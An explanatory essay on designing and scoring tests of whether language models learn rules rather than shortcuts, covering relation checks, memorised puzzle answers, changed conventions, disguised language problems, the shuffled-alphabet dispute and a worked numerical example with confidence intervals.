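Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DEVAL*, give a general definition. Let *f* be the correct mapping from inputs to outputs. *T* is the set of input pairs that differ by the chosen change, and *R* is the set of output pairs that differ in the required way. The relation is valid for the task if, for all inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ that *f* covers,

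(*x*₁, *x*₂) ∈ *T* ⇒ (*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)) ∈ *R*

In words, whenever two inputs differ by the chosen change, their correct outputs differ in the required way. A model *M* then gets the score

γ = number of pairs in *T* with (*M*(*x*₁), *M*(*x*₂)) ∈ *R* / number of pairs in *T*

In one example, a model must find the path between two points in a tree, which is a network without loops. Swapping the start and the end must reverse the path. If the path from A to D is A, B, D, the path from D to A must be D, B, A. One short script swaps the points, and another checks whether the model's second answer is the reverse of its first.

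This works because a tree has only one path between any two points. In a network with loops, a model could take one correct route out and a different correct route back, and the script would mark it wrong. Li and colleagues call the networks trees in one place and undirected graphs, which can have loops, in another, so some of the recorded failures may have been correct answers.

Like verifiers, these scripts need to be tested on answers known to be correct. Another relation stacks a picture of vehicles on top of a copy of itself, which should double the vehicle count. But the printed script checks that the first count is double the second, so it would reject a correct pair such as 3 and 6.

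Li and colleagues tested six models on seven kinds of task, including logic, code and multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 69.8%, Claude 3.5 59.6%, GPT-4o 52.5% and GPT-3.5 28.9%. The six models averaged 49.1% for general relations, such as symmetry, and 34.3% for relations specific to one task. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

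To find out why models failed, Li and colleagues asked them to write out their reasoning on a sample of failures, then had GPT-4o sort the errors into three types. In about 25%, the model kept the same output although the input had changed. In 20%, it changed the output without working out how it should change. In the remaining 55%, it identified the right change but still gave a wrong final answer. The largest group therefore looks more like trouble applying a relation than failure to see it. But GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that its labels are less reliable than an expert's.

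### Wrong answers that pass

A model that ignores its input passes every check that requires the output to stay the same. In DEVAL, Li and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on pairs of questions and answers, and its score on relations that require an unchanged output rose from 41.9% to 87.0%. Its score on relations that require a change barely improved. The researchers conclude that the model became more robust, but a model that had learned to repeat its first answer would show the same pattern.

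A relation that usually requires a change can have a similar gap. DEVAL reverses the five options of a multiple-choice question, so A becomes E and B becomes D. The middle option stays C, so a model that always answers C passes every time. Moving each option down one place, with the last going to the top, closes the gap because every option gets a new letter.

Two wrong answers can also satisfy a relation. Li and colleagues give the example of Mike, who is 5 and has a father aged 35. When Mike is 23, his father must be 53. A model that wrongly outputs 40 for the father's first age and then 58 for the second passes, because the father's age rises by 18, as Mike's does. In the path task, the script compares the answers only with each other, so the paths A, Z, D and D, Z, A would pass even if Z had no connection to A or D.

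Li and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to work out how the output should change and then apply that change to their first answer. It improved scores by an average of 15.2%, but it can do this without making answers more accurate. In their example, the model gives 54 for the first integral and adds 8 to get 62 for the second. If it had given 50 for the first, the same steps would have produced 58, and the pair would still have passed.

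Wrong answers often pass relation checks. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 of these checks on GPT-4 and two openly available models, using questions with known answers. The relation failed in 18% of the checks. Their averages imply that the first answer was wrong in about 36% of checks, and that in about 26% it was wrong but the relation still held, so the checks missed around seven in ten wrong answers.

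Cho and colleagues examined 937 failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. The rest were false alarms, which are hard to avoid in ordinary language because a paraphrase can change a text's meaning. With number lists and coloured grids, a program can make exactly the intended change.

A test builder can mix relations that require the answer to change with relations that require it to stay the same, and report the two scores separately. A model that never changes its answer fails the first kind, and one that always changes it fails the second. The two questions in each pair should also go into separate conversations. DEVAL asked both in one, which let the model see its first answer and adjust it.

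Closing the second loophole requires at least some reference answers. If a relation allows only one second output for each first output, the results fall into four groups.

| First answer | Relation holds | Relation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Both answers right | Second answer wrong |
| Wrong | Both wrong in a consistent way | First wrong, second right or wrong |

One reference answer can then cover many inputs. Starting from [2,6,3], a tester can reach all six orderings of those numbers by swapping the two smaller numbers and moving the largest one. If a model is right on one ordering and satisfies the relation at every step, it must be right on all six. The rule that moves the largest number to the front fails as soon as the tester checks any one of its answers.

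The lower left group is also worth reading, because wrong answers that satisfy several relations suggest that the model is consistently following a different rule.

### Answering the question before the change

When a model has seen a question many times, it may give the familiar answer even after a change to the question has made that answer wrong. A tester can measure this by counting how often the model's output on changed questions matches the answers to the originals.

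*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse than people on the altered versions. The models often gave the remembered solution to the original, or an explanation that no longer fitted the puzzle.

*MatheMagic* (2025) applies the same idea to rules that a model must infer. It changes the rules of arithmetic, demonstrates the new ones with examples, and counts how many of the model's answers would be right in ordinary arithmetic. With more examples, Qwen2.5 32B partly adapted, but it still gave the ordinary answer more often than chance would predict. The count is compared with chance because a wrong answer may match the ordinary one by coincidence, especially when most answers are small whole numbers.

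*ReverseMath* (2026) reverses mathematics problems so that they ask for a different quantity. Models sometimes still gave the original answer, and did so more often on older collections of problems than on newer ones such as AIME 2025. We would expect this if they had memorised the older problems. But chance matches are also less likely on AIME, where answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

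In one example, the original answer was 20 and the reference answer to the reversed problem was −1. The model calculated −1, stated that a number of feet can't be negative, and ended with "100 − |−1| = 20". The left side equals 99, so the 20 more likely came from memory than from the arithmetic. But rejecting a negative answer was reasonable, because a reference answer of −1 feet suggests that reversing the problem made it invalid. A tester should remove such an item before calculating accuracy.

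### Changing symbols and conventions

A tester can also change the symbols or conventions of a whole problem while keeping the reasoning the same. With coloured grids, the tester could swap red and blue in every demonstration and in the test input. The output should then have the same swap, unless the rule depends on those particular colours.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the conventions of 11 tasks. They asked models to add in base 9, to run Python programs in which lists start at position 1 instead of 0, and to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, so 25 + 37 is 63, and a model that answers 62 has added in base 10.

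GPT-4 and three other models of the time did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, but consistently worse than on the usual versions. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the new convention, for example by asking which number comes after 18 in base 9 (it is 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so it had not simply overlooked the instruction.

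Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a changed task may be harder in itself, since sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10. This can't explain the whole drop, because models did better in base 8 than in base 9, although base 8 needs more digits. They also did better in base 16 than in bases 9 and 11, and better in base 8 than in base 11. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so familiarity helped, but the models may still have had some general idea of how to carry a digit. The same models tended to do well under both the usual and the changed conditions, and the researchers conclude that reasoning and recitation can exist side by side.

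Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective*, measured how much models rely on particular symbols. They might, for instance, write a binary sum with A and B instead of 0 and 1. If Γ is a model's accuracy with the usual symbols and Γ_M its accuracy with the new ones, the reliance measure is

Δ = Γ − Γ_M

For Llama 3.3 70B, new symbols for the operations gave a Δ of 0.11, and new symbols for the numbers gave 0.42.

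Δ is easy to misread because a model can't lose more accuracy than it had. If one model falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and another from 0.3 to 0, both have a Δ of 0.3, but the first keeps two-thirds of its accuracy and the second keeps none. A model that fails everything from the start has a Δ of zero, the same as one with perfect abstraction.

Ma and colleagues partly deal with this by requiring a low Δ together with a high Γ. However, they report an average Γ of 0.22 for Llama 3.3 70B and a Δ of 0.43 when all the symbols change. The two figures can't come from the same items, because the model would then have scored below zero with the new symbols. Anyone who uses the measure should publish both accuracies for the same tasks.

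New symbols can also add work. In this test the rules keep their original symbols, so the solver has to translate between the two sets. Computer science students scored 97% on one task with new symbols but 47% on another, which suggests the second was hard for anyone.

After training on one kind of task remapped to new symbols, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 13% to 60% on that kind but made no similar gain on another. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly memorised the mapping.

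### Disguised language puzzles

In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, and the solver has to work out the grammar. A model that already knows the language can skip that step, so they replaced the letters to make the language unrecognisable. They took more care than most to keep the disguised problems solvable.

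Replacing letters at random would have ruined some problems. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after e or i and *-suz* after o or u, with two more forms for the other vowels. The replacement has to keep e paired with i and o paired with u, or the pattern becomes much harder to find. Experts wrote a separate set of permitted changes for each problem, and two medallists from the international competition confirmed that a sample of the changed problems could still be solved by the same steps.

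The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems, and GPT-5 scored highest on the disguised ones, at 0.48. The disguise removed a shortcut. When Khouja and colleagues left out the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still scored 0.08 on the originals but only 0.02 on the disguised ones. In one original, it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without that information. Disguising five new problems that had not yet appeared online also lowered scores, so models were using their knowledge of the languages as well as any remembered answers.

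Unusual strings of letters might also be harder for a model to process, whether or not it has learned the rule. Khouja and colleagues tested this by separating the letters with dashes, which did not improve the model's scores. But the model scored below 9% on every version, too low for the test to show much.

Scoring each model on its worst version of each problem lowered GPT-5's score to 0.29. If GPT-5 had an independent 48% chance of getting each of the seven versions right, it would have got all seven right on only 0.6% of single-answer questions, so it probably solved a good share of the problems reliably.

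### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

Told that *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, most people say that *i j k l* becomes *i j k m*. In 2023, Taylor Webb and two colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles reported that GPT-3 did better than students on most types of these problems. They took this as evidence that GPT-3 could reason by analogy.

In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested GPT-3 on problems that used a shuffled alphabet. The prompt listed the new order, beginning *x y l k w b*, and the "next" letter meant the next one in that list. GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly all types of problem.

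Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested people and models with 28 shuffled alphabets and several made of symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% and did about equally well with every kind of alphabet. GPT-4 averaged 45% and did worse with the unfamiliar ones. Yet when asked only for the letter before or after a given one, GPT-4 was right at least 97% of the time. On the hardest problems, both people and models did badly with every alphabet, including the usual one.

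Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the new alphabets made the problems harder in a way unrelated to analogy. They argued that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the list, which requires counting, a known weakness of language models. When they let GPT-4 run code, which it used to find the positions, it was about as accurate as people, while without code it was much less accurate. They also found that 46% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

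Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the problems require counting. A solver needs to know only which letter comes next in the list, and GPT-4 knew that. They also object that the code changes the task by turning *b f z t* into 5, 6, 7, 8, which replaces an unfamiliar order with a very familiar one.

GPT-4's success at naming neighbouring letters weakens the counting explanation. But Lewis and Mitchell deliberately used simple prompts that gave the model no room to reason, and naming one letter is easier than comparing whole strings. The code experiment changed two things at once. Without code, GPT-4 had to give only its answer, while with code it usually wrote out long reasoning as well. Either the code or the reasoning could have caused the improvement, and allowing reasoning without code would have separated their effects.

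Long, Xu and Parhi came close to running that test in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (November 2026). They gave five newer models Webb and colleagues' problems, and do not mention any code tools. Half the problems use neighbouring letters, and half use letters two places apart.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
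| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

On the harder half, GPT-5.4 scored almost twice the 51.5% that people had scored in the earlier study. At low reasoning effort, it scored 89.33% on the easier half. Raising the effort removed over nine-tenths of its errors, so most of them can't have come from a fixed inability to solve such problems.

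This is good evidence that a language model can now do the task, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 failed. The study used a single shuffled alphabet, which Hodel and West published in 2023, so the newer models may have been trained on it.

The overall scores also combine very different results on the six types of problem. With letters two places apart, Kimi-K3 scored 48% on problems that require replacing a letter that breaks the sequence, but averaged about 93% on the other five types. Qwen3.8-27B scored 3% on that type and about 75% on the rest. Some answers marked wrong may follow other valid rules, because each problem has only one demonstration and the scorer accepts only the intended answer. If *f g h i* becomes *f g h j*, for example, a solver could take the rule to be "replace the last letter with *j*".

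### Comparing the model's drop with people's

Lewis and Mitchell's best evidence comes from a different puzzle in the same study, where counting is an unlikely explanation. The solver has to fill in a blank in a three-by-three grid of digits. The blank is normally in the bottom right corner. When they moved it elsewhere, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a sample grid, so it had not misread the layout.

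To allow for a change that makes a test harder for everyone, a tester can subtract people's drop from the model's:

extra drop = (model's score before − after) − (people's score before − after)

The figures below are in percentage points. A negative drop means that scores rose.

| Change to the test | Solver | Model's drop | People's drop | Extra drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the blank in a digit grid | GPT-4 | 33.3 | −5.6 | 38.9 |
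| Replaced the digits with symbols | GPT-4 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Disguised the language | All models tested | 8.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Disguised the language | Reasoning models | 5.8 | 5.7 | 0.1 |

The last two rows come from a trial by Khouja and colleagues, in which 172 people each attempted either an original or a disguised puzzle. The trial covered only six fairly easy problems, and on those the disguise lowered reasoning models' scores no more than it lowered people's. A tester who saw only the models' drop could easily have attributed all of it to a lack of reasoning ability.

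Equal drops can have different causes. The disguise may slow people down because the spelling is unfamiliar, while a model may do worse because it can no longer use a language it knows. A large extra drop for the model doesn't prove that it lacks the rule, since people may be better at handling an odd layout. General difficulty alone doesn't explain GPT-4's 39 points, and the other cause was most likely a tendency to continue the grid from its last digit.

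A test builder who can't run a human trial can at least use a control that is equally unfamiliar but easier. For shuffled alphabets, this could mean printing each letter beside the one that follows it, so that the solver doesn't have to search the list. If the model then succeeds, the search caused its earlier failures. Each problem should also have its own newly shuffled alphabet, which a program can easily generate, to prevent models from training on a published one.

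## One small evaluation worked through with numbers

Suppose four solvers take the number-list test, whose rule is to move the largest number to the end. The copier returns every list unchanged, and the sorter puts every list in ascending order. The slipping solver knows the rule but leaves the last number off its answer on one list in five, at random. The careful solver knows the rule and never makes a mistake. Since we know which rule each solver follows, we can see which checks classify it correctly.

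Software engineers test their tests in much the same way. In mutation analysis, they plant many small faults in a program and measure the share that the tests detect (*Measuring the Checker*, 2026). *GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write game code, uses 666 solutions, each made to break one requirement. A scorer that checked only the final state of the game would have accepted 236 of them (35%), and one that ran only the preview scenario would have accepted 508 (76%).

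### Which lists expose which solver

With three different numbers there are only six orderings, so we can check them all.

| Input | Correct output | Copier | Sorter | Exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] | [1,2,3] | Pass | Pass | Neither |
| [2,1,3] | [2,1,3] | Pass | Fail | The sorter |
| [1,3,2] | [1,2,3] | Fail | Pass | The copier |
| [3,1,2] | [1,2,3] | Fail | Pass | The copier |
| [2,3,1] | [2,1,3] | Fail | Fail | Both |
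| [3,2,1] | [2,1,3] | Fail | Fail | Both |

Over all six, output accuracy is 33% for the copier, 50% for the sorter, 80% on average for the slipping solver and 100% for the careful one. The two solvers that use the rule score higher than the two that don't.

But a test author could easily write test items that look like the demonstrations. In both [3,9,4] and [8,1,5], the largest number comes first or in the middle and the other two are ascending. Only the orderings [1,3,2] and [3,1,2] have that shape. On such lists the copier scores 0%, the sorter 100%, the slipping solver 80% and the careful solver 100%, so the sorter outranks the slipping solver, which knows the rule. More lists of the same shape would not help, because out of 1,000 the sorter would get all of them right and the slipping solver about 800.

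The single list [2,3,1] is a more informative test, because the copier and the sorter both get it wrong. So does a model using the earlier shortcut of moving numbers above 7 to the end, which would leave this list unchanged.

An author who draws lists at random needs several to be fairly sure of the same result. Each list has a 1/2 chance of failing to detect the sorter, so the chance that *k* lists all fail is (1/2)ᵏ.

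| Solver | Chance of passing *k* random lists | Lists needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Copier | (1/3)ᵏ | 3 |
| Sorter | (1/2)ᵏ | 5 |
| Slipping solver | (4/5)ᵏ | 14 |

Slips are harder to detect than either wrong rule. In a single run over the six orderings, the slipping solver gets all six right 26% of the time and cannot be told apart from the careful solver. About 10% of the time it gets three or fewer right, which is no better than the sorter.

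### Scores on the other checks

For the next check, each solver writes its rule as a program, and a computer runs it on all 504 lists of three different numbers from 1 to 9. Assume that every solver reports its rule truthfully, though a real model might not, and that the slipping solver writes its program without mistakes. The copier's program gets 168 lists right, the sorter's 252, and the other two all 504. The slipping solver now matches the careful one because the computer applies the rule for it.

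Since we know the rules, we can also apply the earlier formula, which subtracts false passes from output accuracy and adds false fails. The slipping solver had found the rule on 80 − 0 + 20 = 100% of the items, and the sorter on 50 − 50 + 0 = 0%.

The relation check that adds 10 to every number catches neither the copier nor the sorter, since both satisfy the relation every time. The slipping solver satisfies it only when it gets both lists right (64%) or slips on both in the same way (4%), so it gets 68% on the score that Li and colleagues define, the lowest of the four.

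As before, swapping the two smaller numbers detects only the sorter, and moving only the largest number detects only the copier. A tester who can test only one relation should therefore choose it to detect a particular shortcut.

Finally, suppose a solver must pass five independent tests. The slipping solver passes all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Beger and colleagues report an independence baseline calculated the same way. If all five lists resemble the demonstrations, the sorter still scores 100%, so its undeserved lead over the slipping solver grows from 20 points to 67. Requiring five correct answers therefore makes a badly chosen set of items more misleading. With five lists like [2,3,1], the tester could instead require only three correct answers. The slipping solver would then pass 94% of the time, and the copier and the sorter would never pass.

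The table gives every score as a percentage. The slipping solver's are long-run averages, except for its program.

| Check | Copier | Sorter | Slipping solver | Careful solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six orderings | 33 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| The two that need no change | 100 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| The four that need a change | 0 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| Lists shaped like the demonstrations | 0 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
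| Lists like [2,3,1] and [3,2,1] | 0 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Written rule, run on 504 lists | 33 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Add 10 to every number | 100 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| Swap the two smaller numbers | 100 | 0 | 68 | 100 |
| Move only the largest number | 0 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| Five random lists, all correct | 0.4 | 3 | 33 | 100 |

The careful solver gets 100% in every row, so a perfect score on any one check is consistent with knowing the rule. But in six of the ten rows, at least one other solver also gets 100%.

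### How many lists are enough

These percentages are exact or long-run figures, but a tester sees only one sample. Suppose the slipping solver gets 24 of 30 lists right. The Wilson interval gives a range of true accuracies that fit such a result. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the limits as

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

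where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of items and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 30, this becomes

(0.864 ± 0.157) / 1.128

or 63% to 90%. A sorter that got 15 of 30 random lists right would have an interval of 33% to 67%, which overlaps the slipping solver's. At an accuracy of 80%, it takes about 60 lists to bring the margin down to 10 points either way, and about 250 to bring it down to 5.

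The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), fails when a solver gets everything right, because the margin is then zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data and found that, with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian method, which each take a few lines of Python.

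For a perfect score on *n* questions, the lower Wilson limit is *n*/(*n* + 3.84). Six out of six gives a range of 61% to 100%, and 30 out of 30 gives 89% to 100%. A lower limit of 95% requires 73 correct answers out of 73.

Many published tests give no such range. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. About 81% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, but only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

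An interval accounts only for the random variation from sampling lists of the kind the tester used. The sorter would get 30 out of 30 on lists shaped like the demonstrations, and its interval of 89% to 100% would be correct for lists of that shape.

The right interval also depends on what we want to estimate. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population they represent. The sorter gets three of the six orderings right, so the Wilson formula gives an interval of 19% to 81%. If we care only about these six orderings, that interval is far too wide, because the sorter would get the same three right on every run. The interval makes sense only if the six orderings are a random sample from a larger collection.

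### What repeated runs add

A tester who can afford 30 answers could use 30 lists once each or six lists five times each. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use a formula that shows the difference. With *N* lists and *R* runs of each,

variance of the score = (*B* + *W*/*R*) / *N*

*B* measures how much the chance of success differs between lists, and *W* measures how much the result varies between runs on the same list. The last two columns of the table below give the standard error of the score, in percentage points, for lists drawn at random.

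| Solver | *B* | *W* | 30 lists, once each | 6 lists, five times each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0.22 | 0 | 8.6 | 19.2 |
| Sorter | 0.25 | 0 | 9.1 | 20.4 |
| Slipping solver | 0 | 0.16 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Careful solver | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testing the slipping solver on the same list again is as informative as testing it on a new one, but repeating a list adds no information about the sorter, because it always gives the same answer to the same list.

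Real models seem to lie between the two but closer to the sorter. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Unlimited runs of each problem would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%. Treating every run as a separate problem gave intervals about half the correct width for performance on new problems, and about twice the correct width for performance on the same 99.

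The error can be larger. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests models on strategic games, compares ordinary Wilson intervals with intervals that account for repeated trials sharing a prompt and a game. The latter were typically about four times as wide.

Zhou and colleagues advise running two or three repeats as a pilot and using the rest of the budget for new problems. This applies even more to number lists, because a generator can write new ones with almost no effort. The generator should also produce the same number of lists in each ordering. With five of each, the sorter always scores 15 out of 30, which eliminates the 9-point standard error.

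A second run helps distinguish slips from a wrong rule. The sorter fails on the same lists both times, while the slipping solver fails on different ones. One measure of this is the number of lists passed in both runs divided by the number passed in at least one. It is 1 for the sorter and averages about 0.67 for the slipping solver.

Beger and colleagues report this overlap for puzzles on which a model passed all five of their tests, with values from 0.49 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each model had been equally likely to pass every puzzle, we would expect about 0.24 for Kimi and 0.41 for Gemini. So the failures were more concentrated on particular puzzles than random slips would be. The models may have used wrong rules on those puzzles, or slips may just be more likely on them.

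### The cheapest set of checks

A tester needs only 14 different lists of the same kind as [2,3,1] and [3,2,1], with one answer to each, to tell all four invented solvers apart. The copier and the sorter fail every list, but their wrong answers identify them because the copier repeats the input and the sorter always puts it in ascending order. The slipping solver gets most of the lists right but has a 96% chance of failing at least one, while the careful solver fails none. If the scorer records only passes and fails, adding [2,1,3] separates the copier, which passes it, from the sorter, which fails it.

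A tester without reference answers needs only a slightly larger test. It could use four pairs of lists that differ by swapping the two smaller numbers, and four pairs that differ only in the position of the largest number, for 16 answers in all. The sorter fails every pair with swapped numbers, and the copier fails every pair in which the largest number moves. The slipping solver has a 95% chance of failing at least one pair. Checking one answer by hand would guard against a solver that consistently moves the largest number to the front.

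These sets are so small because we knew all the candidate rules in advance. *Measuring the Checker* warns that testing a scorer on ten hand-planted bugs measures little, since the scorer may still miss whole families of faults. The 14 lists have a similar gap: they all need a change, so the earlier solver that always changes something would pass every one. Including [2,1,3], which needs no change, fixes that too, because this solver would swap the first two numbers.

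### An order of work

The scores suggest starting with the work that takes the least effort and provides the most information, much of which can be done before running any model. The author writes down the intended rule, including how it handles ties, and a second person writes a verifier from that description. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, likewise recommends that evaluators define in advance exactly what they are measuring. The guidance is for people who run existing tests, but it applies at least as well to people building new ones.

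The author then writes a small program for each shortcut that fits the demonstrations, such as copying or sorting, and runs these programs on the planned items. If any of them gets full marks, the items need changing. A program that follows the intended rule should get full marks, and if it doesn't, the scorer is faulty. This step doesn't require running the model, and it would have caught the worst result above, the sorter's 100%.

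The next step is a pilot with the real model. NAAIMES suggests exploring with about two to five items and reading the answers for misunderstood instructions and formatting errors. It also advises keeping the items used to adjust the prompt separate from those used for the final score. A tester who has a generator can draw new lists for the final run.

In the main run, the tester should use all six orderings, with extra lists like [2,3,1], and report the results in groups. Running the same lists a second time shows whether the model fails on the same ones. It is worth asking the model for the rule as a program only after that, mainly to explain the failures. If the program handles the lists that the model got wrong, slips are the more likely explanation.

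Relation checks can wait if there is a verifier, because on this test they catch nothing that the verifier misses. If nobody can write a verifier, relation checks take its place. Tests of several uses of the rule should come last, since a score of 33% on five tests is hard to interpret until the tester knows how often the model slips on a single test.

### What to report

Suppose we run the slipping solver twice on the same test of 60 lists, ten of each ordering. The numbers in this example report are invented but typical of this solver.

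| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended rule | Move the largest number to the end and keep the rest in order; no repeated numbers |
| Who fixed it | The author, in writing, before the first run; a second person wrote the verifier |
| Demonstrations | [3,9,4] to [3,4,9] and [8,1,5] to [1,5,8] |
| Copy baseline | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Score for sorting | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Output accuracy, first run | 48 of 60 (80%), 95% interval 68% to 88% |
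| Lists that expose both copying and sorting | 16 of 20 (80%), 95% interval 58% to 92% |
| Second run | 47 of 60; 38 lists right in both runs |
| Written rule | Right on all 504 lists, including the 12 failed in the first run |
| Wrong answers, first run | All 12 leave out the last number |

A report on a real model should also give the exact version, the provider, the reasoning effort and the number of attempts allowed for each list. The intervals here come from the first run alone. Pooling both runs into 95 out of 120 would narrow them, which is justified for a solver whose errors are random but not for a model whose failures cluster on certain lists.

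The second and third rows matter because the demonstrations fit sorting as well as they fit the intended rule. If the report includes the demonstrations and the full answers, a reader who thinks sorting is the more natural rule can rescore the test by that rule. The sorter then gets 100% and the careful solver 50%.
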